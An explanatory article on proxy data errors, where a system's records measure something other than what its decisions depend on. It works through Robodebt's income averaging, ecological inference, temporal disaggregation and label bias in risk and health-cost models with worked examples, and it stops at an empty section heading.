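# Proxy data errors: when a system's data do not measure the quantity it is meant to regulate

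## What a system is meant to regulate and what its data record

Proxy data errors occur when a decision depends on one fact about a person but an automated system uses a record of a different fact. A benefits agency needs to know what someone earned in a given fortnight, but it holds a tax total for the year. A hospital wants to find the patients who most need care, but its database lists what each patient cost. Even when the stored figures are accurate, the decisions can be wrong because they depend on an inference from the figure to the fact, and often nobody has tested that inference. Such errors occur in rules that a clerk could apply with a calculator as well as in machine-learning models.

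Suppose a casual worker in Australia is employed by a warehouse all year but gets shifts only in the busy half. She earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. In the other 13 she earns nothing, claims a benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. Her employer reports $26,000 to the tax office. The benefits agency later obtains that total, divides it by 26 and gets $1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she had no work. Because she reported no earnings for 13 fortnights, she appears to have concealed wages in each of them.

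Glenn (2017), who investigated complaints about federal agencies as Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, explained in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that a person's benefit for a fortnight legally depends on their income in that fortnight, while the tax system is concerned with income over the year. Dividing the year's total evenly across fortnights assumes steady earnings. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year does not line up with the tax year.

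The worker's income in a particular fortnight is the *target quantity*, the real-world fact that the decision is supposed to depend on. The annual tax total is the *record*, the stored data that the system uses. The agency uses this total as a *proxy*, which is a recorded quantity used in place of the target quantity. The calculation, called *income averaging*, divides income recorded for a long period evenly over shorter periods, as if the person had earned it at a steady rate.

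Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use two related terms from social science. An abstraction such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness is a "construct", and the way someone turns it into numbers is its "operationalization". They trace many of the harms that computer scientists discuss as fairness problems to mismatches between the two. Nobody can observe their constructs directly, whereas an employer's payroll may well show a fortnight's pay. The term "target quantity" covers both facts that no one could have recorded and facts that the agency merely doesn't hold.

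### From event to decision

An organisation records part of an event for its own purposes. A system later uses that record to infer something about the event, and a decision is based on the inference. In the worker's case, the events were shifts on particular days. The tax office needed only the total pay for the year, so the data that reached the benefits agency did not show when the worker had earned it. Averaging then spread the pay evenly across the year.

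The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the Australian debt scheme that became known as Robodebt, describes how this chain worked in the scheme. The system took a person's annual income from tax office data and averaged it over the fortnights of the year. It then calculated how much this average exceeded the income the person had reported for a fortnight. The agency invited the person to rebut the inference of under-reporting and, if they failed, demanded repayment of the corresponding benefit. The averaging step substituted an estimate for the person's actual fortnightly income. The later steps were subtraction and correspondence, which a programmer could check without encountering the assumption that people earn their income in equal instalments. The system used a fixed rule and no machine learning.

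In a trained model, the substitution happens earlier, when developers choose the label, which is the outcome recorded for each past case that the model learns to predict. A hospital's files have no column for medical need, so developers who want to predict need use a column that does exist, such as spending. A proxy used as a label in this way is called a *proxy label*. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y* for the unobserved target and Y for the observed proxy. They split model building into a measurement step, where developers decide what in the data will stand for Y*, and a prediction step, where the model learns to estimate that proxy from other information. Their examples include re-arrest as a proxy for recidivism and supervisors' reviews as a proxy for job performance.

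Developers take the measurement step even if they don't notice it, because adopting a label implies a claim about what it measures. Five of the published methods that Guerdan and colleagues catalogued assumed that Y* and Y are the same. A systematic difference between the two is called *label bias*, and it is often larger for some groups than for others. For instance, two patients with equal needs but unequal access to care will probably have unequal bills.

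Anyone who reads the averaging rule can find the division by 26. When developers train a model, they substitute the proxy for the intended quantity by choosing the label, and the finished model contains no line that shows this choice. Someone who inspects the model without asking what it learned to predict can therefore miss the substitution.

### Accurate records of the wrong thing

A proxy data error occurs when a record is accurate but measures the wrong thing. The warehouse worker's tax record correctly shows that she earned $26,000, so it contains nothing to correct, and the usual checks on data quality do not detect the problem. Inaccurate records can also lead to bad decisions. In some of the complaints that Glenn examined, the tax office held the wrong dates of employment, and correcting those dates improves the calculation.

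Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran many of those checks. It used only income data in the tax office's top three confidence ratings. It put dates into a common format and ignored trivial differences, such as a missing "Pty Ltd" in a company's name. It repeated the data matching (comparing two sets of records about the same people to find differences) before releasing old cases, in case someone had since amended a tax return. Out of roughly six million matches, around 20 a year linked records of different people. Glenn concluded that the resulting debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS".

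In a narrow sense that was right, because the total was correct and the arithmetic followed from it. But none of these checks compared an averaged fortnightly figure with the actual one. Glenn did warn that averaging could overstate a debt, and asked whether the department had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, which it had not.

A piece of simple mathematics shows why better records don't help. Jacobs and Wallach start from the measurement of height. Each reading of a ruler equals the true height plus an error:

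reading = *h* + error

If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches *h*. If the instrument measures some other quantity *p* when the target is *t*, careful, repeated readings will approach *p*, but they won't reduce the gap between *p* and *t*. In a fortnight when the worker earned nothing, *t* is zero and *p* is $1,000, so the figure is $1,000 too high even if the tax total is accurate to the cent.

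It is not always clear whether a record is false or true but unsuitable, because whether it counts as an error depends on what one wants to know from it. Glenn gives the example of a student who works for the same employer for two weeks in each holiday. The employer may declare one period of employment, from the first day to the last, despite the long gaps. This hardly matters for an annual tax bill, but when the record is used for a fortnightly benefit, it spreads a few weeks' wages over months of study.

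The averaged figure lacks *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. Validity differs from reliability, which is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Averaging is very reliable, since dividing the same total by 26 always gives the same answer. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), a paper on testing AI systems that produce text and images, takes the strict view that nobody should use measurements that lack validity, however reliable they are. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, which seems more workable because few measures of anything important would pass an all-or-nothing test.

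Some tests of validity are weaker than they look. Checking whether a figure is plausible can miss errors. The averaged figure of $1,000 a fortnight, for example, arouses no suspicion because it is an ordinary wage. Agreement with another measure is good evidence only if that other measure is valid. A reoffending risk score built on arrest data will probably agree with other scores built on arrest data, and this agreement hides the fault they share.

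Repeating a measurement in a slightly different way can sometimes expose a proxy data error. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch finding about Universal Credit, a British benefit that counted the wages a claimant received within a one-month window. Paydays on 30 March and 29 April could fall in the same window, so two monthly wages of £1,000 looked like one of £2,000. The developers might have foreseen this error if they had moved the start of the window and compared the results. This check would not work on an annual total, which gives the same average for every fortnight.

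The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier research on child welfare, is more useful there. It involves supposing that a model could predict the proxy perfectly and asking what concerns would remain. Income averaging is close to a real example, because the division involves no prediction error and the worker still gets a bill for money she doesn't owe.

### Wrong period, wrong thing, wrong situation

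A system's data can fail to match the quantity it is meant to regulate in several ways. One is the *wrong period*, in which the record covers the right person and the right kind of fact but the wrong stretch of time. A system makes this error when it uses annual income in place of a fortnight's income.

Using health spending to measure health need is a case of the *wrong thing*. Even if the data cover the right dates, they record spending rather than illness. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives a similar example from employment, in which past salary is used as a proxy for the quality of an employee.

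Using a flight booking as evidence of living abroad is a case of the *wrong situation*, in which the data record an event that often accompanies a state of affairs but doesn't establish it. HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority, saw an opportunity to match Child Benefit records against airline data to find claimants who had been out of the country for more than 12 weeks, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reported that the travel records included unused bookings, so a genuine booking could belong to a family that never boarded the plane.

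Distinguishing these cases matters because they need different repairs. Payslips can settle a question about the period because they record the same quantity in finer detail. Billing data measure spending rather than need, however detailed they are, so the designers have to find another variable. Somebody has to find out where the family with the unused tickets lives.

### Two neighbouring problems

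In writing about discrimination, "proxy" often means an input that stands in for a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A lender that never asks about race may still use a postcode that largely reveals it, and the worry is that its decisions then depend on race. In a proxy data error, the proxy replaces the quantity that the decision is supposed to depend on. Income averaging, for example, can harm a casual worker of any race.

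The two problems overlap. Where one racial group has had less access to care than another with the same needs, a model that treats spending as need will repeat the disparity. Jacobs and Wallach discuss this under "discriminant validity", the requirement that measurements of two things correlate only as far as the things themselves are related. On that view, a measure can correlate with race and still be valid. Given the country's history, a measure of Americans' socioeconomic status that was uncorrelated with race would be suspect. An unexpected correlation is a reason to examine the label, and deleting the postcode from the inputs would not change the label.

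The other related problem is that a measure can become less accurate because people aim at it, an effect often called Goodhart's law. Schools that teach to a test are the familiar example. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) class such strategic behaviour as a threat to reliability over time. They class "target misalignment", their term for a gap between what an algorithm was intended to predict and what it does predict, as a threat to validity. They also say that their categories overlap, and a single system can have both problems. But the annual total was already a poor measure of a fortnight's income before anyone could have changed their behaviour in response to it.

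### Why designers use proxies

Organisations mostly use proxy data because direct measurements take more resources to collect. Before 2015, the Australian department's data matching found roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and its staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. Each investigation took an officer's time. With the automated system, the department expected to carry out about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. It had legal powers to obtain payroll records but chose to accept averages of the tax data it already held. In *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Ombudsman staff, Meers, Durvasula and colleagues write that this choice was "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system".

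In other settings, the target can be observed only too late, or never. A child-protection hotline worker must decide today whether to investigate a report, and would like to know whether the child will come to harm in the coming year. Coston and colleagues discuss the outcomes that an agency might have on file instead. One is a second report to the hotline, which can occur without harm and may not occur when there is harm. Another is the child's removal from home, which the agency observes only in cases it chooses to investigate. Crime has no complete record either. Arrest data omit crimes that led to no arrest and include wrongful arrests.

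A ban on proxies would therefore rule out many decisions that somebody has to make anyway. Much depends on what the proxy is used for. Under the department's older procedure, a discrepancy in the annual figures was a reason to investigate. An officer asked the recipient for payslips and, if that failed, generally wrote to the employer for payroll records. Staff could average the annual figure only after trying "every possible means of obtaining the actual income information". A false lead under that procedure resulted in some correspondence. From July 2015, staff no longer asked employers for the records, and when a recipient did not respond or responded incompletely, the department used the average to calculate the debt.

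## Why an annual total cannot show what happened in a given fortnight

To calculate a debt from an average, an agency has to recover 26 numbers from their sum. Let y₁ be a person's income in the first fortnight of the year, y₂ the income in the second, and so on, and let Y be the total that the tax office holds:

y₁ + y₂ + … + y₂₆ = Y

An annual total Y is the sum of 26 fortnightly incomes, which gives one equation with 26 unknowns. The first 25 can be any amounts that add up to no more than Y, with the last making up the difference, so infinitely many income histories give the same total. Averaging selects the history in which every fortnight's income is Y/26, but knowing Y doesn't make that history more likely than any other. The legal scholar Terry Carney, writing on the policy blog Austaxpolicy, compared averaging to concluding from yearly averages that the same amount of rain falls every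 fortnight. Michigan's unemployment agency had the same problem on a smaller scale when it spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks.

The ambiguity would be harmless if the benefit depended on income over the year. Australia's family tax benefit works roughly that way. Whiteford and Millar explain in *Timing it wrong* that families estimate their income for the coming year and officials later compare the estimate with the tax return. An estimated 670,000 families were overpaid in the first year of that arrangement. Before it, just over 50,000 a year had ended up with debts. People hated those debts, but an annual total was the right record for calculating them. An unemployment or student payment depends on income in each fortnight, so people with the same annual total can be entitled to very different amounts.

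### A false debt

An invented benefit makes it possible to follow the money. It pays $600 a fortnight to someone with no other income. The first $100 of income makes no difference, and each further dollar reduces the payment by 50 cents until nothing is left. For income *y*, the payment is

B(*y*) = 600 − 0.5 × (*y* − 100) for *y* between $100 and $1,300

with the full $600 below that range and zero above it.

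The warehouse worker earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claimed the benefit. She received 13 × $600 = $7,800 and was entitled to all of it, so she owes nothing. Averaged over the year, her $26,000 becomes $1,000 a fortnight, for which the benefit B(1,000) is $150. The rule therefore treats $450 of each payment as excess and produces a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850.

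A different worker with the same tax total and the same 13 fortnights on benefit would owe back the whole $7,800 if he earned at least $1,300 in every fortnight that he claimed and reported none of it. The annual record is consistent with any debt from nothing to $7,800, and it supports $5,850 no more than any other amount in that range.

Two separate faults contribute to her false debt. One is that averaging moves wages from fortnights in which she made no claim into fortnights in which she did. The other would create a false debt even if she had claimed all year and reported every dollar. In that case she would have received $600 in each idle fortnight and nothing in the working ones, again a total of $7,800. Averaging would put her entitlement at 26 × $150 = $3,900, so the false debt would be $7,800 − $3,900 = $3,900. The remaining $1,950 of the original debt arises because she was on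 benefit for only half the year.

Part-year claims like hers are common. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart, then the main Australian unemployment payment, at the start of the 2015–16 financial year. Around 500,000 joined during the year and 325,000 left. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the royal commission into Robodebt, gives these figures on Austaxpolicy.

The other fault, which accounts for the $3,900, comes from the shape of the schedule. The statistician Noel Cressie explains it in the University of Wollongong's *Robodebt not only broke the laws of the land* (2023) with Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averaging the inputs to a formula instead of its outputs. The average output is at least as large as the output for the average input where the formula's curve bends upwards, and no larger where it bends downwards.

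The invented schedule bends upwards at $1,300 because the benefit cannot fall below zero. Once the worker has earned $1,300 in a fortnight, another $700 does not reduce her benefit any further. Averaging moves that $700 into idle fortnights, where it appears to reduce her benefit by 50 cents for each dollar. The schedule bends downwards at $100, where the reduction begins, so averaging income that varies around that point produces the opposite error.

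### A debt that averaging misses

Suppose a man claims the benefit all year, reports no income and earns $2,600. His average is $100 a fortnight, the most he may earn without penalty, so averaging produces no debt. His actual debt depends on when he earned the money.

| How he earned the $2,600 | Overpayment in each working fortnight | True overpayment for the year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 in each of 26 fortnights | $0 | $0 |
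| $200 in each of 13 fortnights | $50 | $650 |
| $650 in each of 4 fortnights | $275 | $1,100 |
| $1,300 in each of 2 fortnights | $600 | $1,200 |
| $2,600 in one fortnight | $600 | $600 |

Every possible history gives an overpayment between $0 and $1,200. The overpayment is $0 only if he earned $100 or less in every fortnight. Because 26 fortnights at $100 add up to exactly his annual total of $2,600, if he earned less than $100 in any fortnight, he must have earned more than $100 in another. Averaging therefore gives the right answer only if he earned exactly $100 every fortnight.

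For the upper bound, consider how much overpayment each dollar of hidden income can produce. In a fortnight when he earns *y*, between $100 and $1,300, the overpayment is 0.5 × (*y* − 100). Dividing by *y* gives

overpayment per dollar = 0.5 − 50/*y*

which rises as *y* rises. It reaches its peak at $1,300, where he loses $600 of entitlement, or 6/13 of a dollar for every dollar earned. Beyond that point he has no more benefit to lose and the ratio falls. So $2,600 of income can never produce more than 2,600 × 6/13 = $1,200, and two fortnights at $1,300 produce exactly that.

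Real Australian payments were more complicated. Carney mentions an "earnings bank", which gave recipients some credit for earlier fortnights of little or no income. Under such a scheme, a week's work after a period of low income can reduce benefits by less than the same work before it, so the order of the fortnights matters as well as the amounts.

Cressie points out that a rule that applied averages consistently would also have to pay people money. If the man in the example had honestly reported his two fortnights at $1,300, he would have received $600 in each of the other 24. Averaging implies that he was entitled to $600 in all 26, so the agency would appear to owe him $1,200, although he has no right to that money. Cressie suspects that the program contained an instruction to ignore such credits, which would mean it used averages to bill people but never to pay them.

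### What the total does prove

An annual total can still show that someone left income unreported if they were on benefit for the whole year. They had to report their income for every fortnight, so if the employer's total is correct and exceeds everything they reported, some income went unreported. This doesn't follow for someone who claimed for only part of the year, because they may have earned the missing income in fortnights when they weren't claiming and didn't have to report it.

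Under the invented schedule, a person who claimed all year, reported nothing and earned more than $2,600 must have earned more than $100 in at least one fortnight and so been overpaid. But the annual total doesn't determine by how much. With a total of $26,000, the overpayment could be as low as $600, if the person earned $23,500 in one fortnight and $100 in each of the others, or as high as $12,000, if they earned $1,300 in each of 20 fortnights and nothing in the other six. Averaging the total across all 26 fortnights gives an overpayment of $11,700, close to the maximum. A total like this is a good reason to ask for payslips, but it isn't enough to calculate the overpayment.

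Averaging is exact when income is steady. For someone on benefit all year, it also gives the right annual total when income varies, provided income stays on the straight part of the schedule. Whiteford and Millar set a stricter condition, saying that dividing by 26 is useful only if people receive exactly the same income each fortnight. A person whose income alternates between $400 and $800 is entitled to $450 and $250 in turn, an average of $350. The benefit calculated on their average income, B(600), is also $350. That figure is wrong in every fortnight, but the errors cancel over the year.

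Very few of the Australians affected had steady incomes. In the data Whiteford analysed for 2010–11 to 2018–19, under 3% of youth payment recipients with earnings had a stable income over the financial year. The share was around 5% for Newstart and for Austudy, a student payment, and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. Among those with variable income, more than 80% had periods in which it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight. Steady income was therefore not a reasonable default, although these figures don't give the number of false debts, since some of that variation would have stayed on a straight part of the schedule.

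### Why the people flagged are mostly the wrong people

Most of the debts that averaging produces could be false even if averaging worked for most recipients.

Suppose a check compares averaged income with reported income and flags 350 people. Of these, 300 reported honestly but had uneven income, and 50 under-reported, so 86% of those flagged are innocent. That share is the same whether the agency checked 10,000 recipients or a million, because honest people with steady incomes show no discrepancy and are never flagged. As a share of all recipients, however, the 300 fall from 3% in the smaller population to 0.03% in the larger one.

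An official who tested the method on a random sample of the 10,000 might find it right about 97% of the time and conclude that the debts were sound. The official would have to sample from the flagged cases to find the problem. Pursuing only the largest apparent debts would not help either, because the honest warehouse worker appears to owe $5,850, while the man who hid $2,600 appears to owe nothing.

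The real share of innocent people depends on how many recipients under-report and how much honest incomes vary, and estimating it doesn't require sending any letters. Cressie recommends simulating a population with realistic incomes in which no one owes anything, running the rule on it, and counting the resulting debts, all of which are false. A second simulation, in which everyone owes something, gives the rate of missed debts.

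### Facts about groups and facts about their members

Sociologists had this problem long before benefit agencies did. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) examined research that used statistics about areas to draw conclusions about the people living in them. Researchers did this because they lacked data on individuals, and Robinson complained that they made the substitution "tacitly rather than explicitly".

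Robinson compared the nine geographic divisions in the 1930 US census. The correlation between a division's percentage of Black residents and its percentage of illiterate residents was 0.946, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Among individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. Divisions with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (−0.619), but among individuals, being foreign-born was positively correlated with being illiterate (0.118). About 10% of the foreign-born people in Robinson's table were illiterate, compared with about 3% of those born in the country.

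The same problem arises in Robinson's figures for New England. In a population of about 6.7 million aged ten and over, 76,000 residents were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. From those totals alone, the number who were both could be anything from zero to 76,000. The census had also counted the overlap, which was 4,000, but a researcher with only the totals could not have worked that out, just as the Australian department could not work out a fortnight's pay from a year's.

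Duncan and Davis responded to Robinson in 1953 by proposing to calculate a range of this kind instead of guessing a point inside it. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026) derives such bounds as a special case of a more general result. It treats Robinson's problem and what statisticians call the change-of-support problem as one question about averaging. Cressie uses "change of support" for the step from yearly to fortnightly income. In one of Huang's simulations, two variables have a correlation of 0.35 across 400 small areas. Grouping those areas into 20 zones in different ways gives correlations between the zone averages from −0.95 to 1.00.

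Many researchers want a single number rather than a range, and getting one requires an added assumption. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) reviews methods for estimating how groups voted from district-wide results. With two groups, each district gives one equation with two unknowns. The methods therefore assume, in one form or another, that how a group votes is unrelated to its share of the local population once the analyst has accounted for other known differences.

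That assumption can be badly wrong. In 1968 the segregationist George Wallace did better in North Carolina counties with more Black residents because white voters there backed him more strongly. In a survey of voters in the former Confederate states, 0.3% of Black respondents reported voting for him. A naive analyst looking only at the county results would conclude that Black voters favoured him. Kuriwaki and McCartan also tested the established methods on elections where the true answer was known, and every method tended to exaggerate the differences in voting between racial groups.

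These researchers could at least compare many districts. The benefits agency had one total for each person and year, made up of as many as 26 unknown fortnightly amounts, and it assumed that those amounts were equal.

### How statisticians split annual totals

Official statisticians often divide totals for long periods into figures for shorter ones, a practice called temporal disaggregation. *ESS guidelines on temporal disaggregation, benchmarking and reconciliation* (Buono, Elliott and colleagues, 2018) recommends it as a feasible alternative where direct measurement would be too costly or difficult. The classic method comes from *Best Linear Unbiased Interpolation, Distribution, and Extrapolation of Time Series* (Chow and Lin, 1971). The method is still used, for example in *From annual to quarterly data* (2026), a paper on Italian government accounts that applies it to part of the public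 pay bill.

The method needs a second series that somebody has measured over the shorter period. *Sparse Temporal Disaggregation* (2021) gives the example of splitting annual GDP into quarters with the help of quarterly business surveys. For each quarter *q*, the statistician assumes that

*y*(*q*) = β × *x*(*q*) + *u*(*q*)

where *y* is the unknown quarterly GDP, *x* is the survey figure and *u* is whatever the survey fails to explain. Nobody has observed *y* by quarter, so the statistician adds up the four quarters on each side and estimates β from several years of annual totals. Multiplying each quarter's survey figure by β gives a first estimate of GDP. The four estimates won't quite add up to the published annual figure, and the last step spreads the difference across the quarters so that they do. As *Temporal Disaggregation of GDP* (2025) explains for the step from quarters to months,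 the method assumes that each period's unexplained part carries over in some proportion into the next, and this determines how the difference is spread.

The method's information about timing comes only from *x* and the assumption about *u*. If *x* contains no survey data, only a constant, and the unexplained parts of different periods are unrelated, the formula gives every period an equal share of the total. Income averaging is therefore the special case of Chow and Lin's method in which there is no information about the short periods.

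Statisticians consider it poor practice to split annual totals into shorter periods without other data, even for whole economies. In *Benchmarking and Reconciliation*, a chapter of its manual on quarterly accounts, the IMF says that splitting annual totals without a related quarterly series "should be minimized". It also warns against a simple method that uses such a series but treats each year separately, because this creates false jumps at the turn of the year. In its worked example, the quarterly indicator grows by 0.8% from the December quarter to the March quarter, but the resulting estimate grows by 2.1%. Averaging wages over each tax year creates the same kind of false jump. A worker who gets a full-time job in January will appear to get a rise on 1 July, when the Australian tax year begins.

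### Good enough for a country

Averaging annual income across fortnights can give the correct total for a population while misstating the income of everyone in it. Suppose 1,000 workers each earn $26,000 a year at $2,000 a fortnight, half of them in the first half of the year and half in the second. Their combined pay is $1 million every fortnight. Dividing each worker's annual income by 26 gives $1,000 a fortnight, which also adds up to $1 million, so averaging would be adequate for calculating the national wage bill. But it misstates each worker's income by $1,000 every fortnight, because each of them actually earned either $2,000 or nothing.

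The errors cancel in total wages because wages add up, but they don't cancel in total benefits because the benefit does not fall at a constant rate as income rises. If the 500 idle workers claim the hypothetical benefit, the true cost is $300,000 a fortnight. Averaging gives all 1,000 workers an entitlement of $150, at a cost of $150,000.

American researchers who forecast the cost of welfare programmes faced this problem decades before Robodebt. Their main survey recorded income for the year, while programmes such as food stamps assessed it by the month. The National Research Council's *Converting Annual to Monthly Values in TRIM2, MATH, and HITSM* (1991) describes how three computer models assigned monthly incomes to the households in the survey. The modellers gradually refined these methods because research had found that many families qualify in some months even though their average income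 over the year is too high.

When modellers made the invented months more variable, the number of households eligible for food stamps rose by 7 percentage points in a model called MATH, the National Academies reported. In another model, TRIM2, the number of working households eligible for a cash benefit for families rose by 13 points, though the total number eligible for that benefit barely changed. *Income and Adjunctive Eligibility of Infants and Children*, a report by a later National Academies panel, found that estimates for a nutrition programme for mothers and young children seriously understated how many children could qualify, partly because they relied on annual income and partly because they didn't fully count children who qualified through other programmes.

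The modellers therefore had to put the unevenness of income back into the data, but they could do this without knowing what each household had earned in March. If the invented monthly figures varied about as much as real ones, the count of eligible households could be close to the truth even if every household's March figure was wrong. No family gained or lost a payment because of these errors. A debt notice, however, goes to one person, and errors in other people's figures cannot offset an error in that person's.

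Statisticians also publish the uncertainty of such estimates. *tempdisagg* (2025), which describes software for making them, shows a 95% prediction interval around quarterly sales estimated by Chow and Lin's method. From the annual total alone, the warehouse worker's pay in any one fortnight could be anywhere from $0 to $26,000.

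## How a model learns the wrong quantity from its training labels

To train a predictive model, developers give it past cases, each with some inputs, such as a patient's age and diagnoses, and a label. The training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions are as close as possible to the labels. A common measure of closeness is the average squared error, and the prediction that minimises it is the average label among people with the same inputs. Write X for the inputs. Y again stands for the proxy label and Y* for the target quantity. With enough data and flexibility, the model approaches

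E[Y | X = x]

which is the expected proxy for people whose inputs are x. The decision depends on the expected target for those people:

E[Y* | X = x]

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the label bias at x:

E[Y − Y* | X = x]

Adding training cases doesn't narrow the gap between the quantity the labels measure and the quantity the model is meant to learn, just as taking more readings doesn't correct an instrument that measures the wrong quantity.

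Random errors in a numerical label can cancel out, as they do in repeated readings of a ruler, but random errors in yes-or-no labels can bias the average. Suppose one label in ten is wrong at random. Among people with a true risk of 2%, the share with a positive label is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 11.6%. Among people with a true risk of 60%, it is 58%. A model that learned these shares would still rank the two groups correctly, but an agency that used it to act on any risk above 10% would act on nearly everybody. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a paper on hand-assigned labels, cites earlier work showing that unsystematic errors in individual labels can bias a model systematically.

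### Equal need, unequal spending

Suppose patients' need for care ranges from 1 to 12, and a hospital wants to offer a special programme to the sickest. It serves two groups, A and B, with 100 patients at each level of need in each group. The health system spends $1,000 per unit of need on patients in group A but only $700 on patients in group B, perhaps because they live further from a clinic. The hospital has bills but no record of patients' need, so its developers train a model to predict spending, and the programme admits everyone whose predicted spending is at least $7,000.

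Suppose also that the model predicts every bill to the dollar. The programme admits patients in group A with a need of 7 or more, but patients in group B need to reach 10. It admits 600 people from A and 300 from B, and it turns away 300 people from B whose needs of 7, 8 or 9 would have been enough in A. The model makes no errors when measured against the label. If the hospital reads each $1,000 as one unit of need, the predictions understate need in group B by 30%, or three units for a patient with a need of 10.

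A label that understated everyone's need by 30% would do much less damage. Patients would stay in the right order, and the hospital could restore the intended threshold by lowering the cut-off to $4,900. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) therefore uses the term "label bias" only where the relationship between proxy and target differs between groups. Its statistical definition uses the best possible prediction of the proxy from all the inputs, including group membership. The label is biased if people from different groups with the same prediction have different expected targets. The hospital's label meets this definition because, at a predicted $7,000, the expected need is 7 in group A and 10 in group B.

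They also describe the problem in terms of causes. Illness leads to medical bills, so a bill is a "downstream" proxy for illness. The bill is an unbiased proxy if group membership is related to bills only through illness, and distance to the clinic breaks that condition. An "upstream" proxy is a cause of the target, such as blood pressure when the target is stroke. This kind of proxy is biased if people in different groups have different stroke rates at the same blood pressure. Mhasawade and colleagues warn that finding such an extra route on a causal diagram doesn't prove statistical bias. Proving it requires further assumptions about how strong the effects are and whether they cancel.

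### Why an extra input can do harm

The hospital's model could predict bills exactly only because it had information about group membership. Suppose the developers remove that information and keep only diagnoses, which in this example determine need exactly. At need *n*, the model now predicts the average bill across the two groups, $850 × *n*, which is too high for every patient in group B and too low for every patient in group A. But it ranks all patients correctly by need, and with the same cut-off it admits people from both groups at a need of 9. When its predictions in thousands of dollars are used as estimates of need, the mean squared error falls from 0.045*n*² to 0.0225*n*².

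Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, work out when this happens. Let X be the inputs a model already has and Z an input that developers might add. Write *f* for the prediction of the proxy that uses both. Then

increase in squared error on the target = gain on the proxy − 2 × E[Cov(*f*, Y* | X)]

The gain on the proxy is the reduction in mean squared error when the model predicts the label, and it is never negative. The covariance term measures whether, among people with the same X, those with higher predictions also have higher values of the target. Adding Z makes predictions of the target worse whenever the gain on the proxy exceeds twice that covariance. If the covariance is zero or negative, this always happens unless Z leaves the predictions unchanged. In the hospital, patients with the same diagnoses have the same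 need, so the covariance is zero and the mean squared error in estimating need rises by as much as the error in predicting bills falls.

For a single input that enters the model linearly, they derive a simpler rule. Developers should leave the input out if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the target in the other, or doesn't correlate with the target at all. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little to do with offending, that person probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. That person is more likely than the other to be arrested again, but less likely to offend again. Including neighbourhood therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

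Data usually show how an input correlates with the proxy but not how it correlates with the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined this problem using 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. One model predicted re-arrest from age and past arrests, and a fuller model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since nobody knows who went on to offend, they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't. The simpler model did better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were assumed to be less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. The fuller model did better when they were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The simulation shows that the better choice of model depends on an assumption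 about crime, but it provides no evidence for either assumption.

Their other test used a measure closer to the target. They trained two models to predict future medical costs from synthetic patient records, which other researchers had released after auditing a health-cost algorithm. One model used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more people who had at least three chronic conditions the following year. Mhasawade and colleagues found a similar effect when they added race to a cost model built on the same records. Black and white patients at the score that triggers a consultation about enrolment then had equal average costs, but the gap in chronic conditions between them grew, which an analyst who checked fairness on costs alone would have missed.

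Later work has extended the result to models that process documents. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then distorted the scores to favour men and trained models on them. The inputs were text embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a document. The embeddings had no field for gender, but another model could predict gender from them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. When the distortion added an average of 2.5 points to men's scores and took the same amount from women's, almost no women remained in the top fifth of applicants.

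A model restricted to 396 criteria that the researchers had drawn up with admissions staff predicted the original scores more accurately than the embedding models did, but predicted the distorted scores less accurately. The 2024 theorem describes this pattern, although Isley and colleagues had injected a bias that depended on gender alone. When they instead simulated an advantage for economics, business and engineering graduates, the restricted model picked weaker classes as the advantage grew, because its criteria included an applicant's degree subject.

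How much harm an extra input does also varies between datasets. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that label bias does more damage where the inputs strongly reveal group membership, and that removing those inputs can help. In two datasets where the inputs revealed little, one from the US census and one from Florida's courts, even the largest label bias made no significant difference to the paper's measure of unfairness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra inputs generally improve predictions of the target when the label contains only independent noise.

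### How past decisions get into the labels

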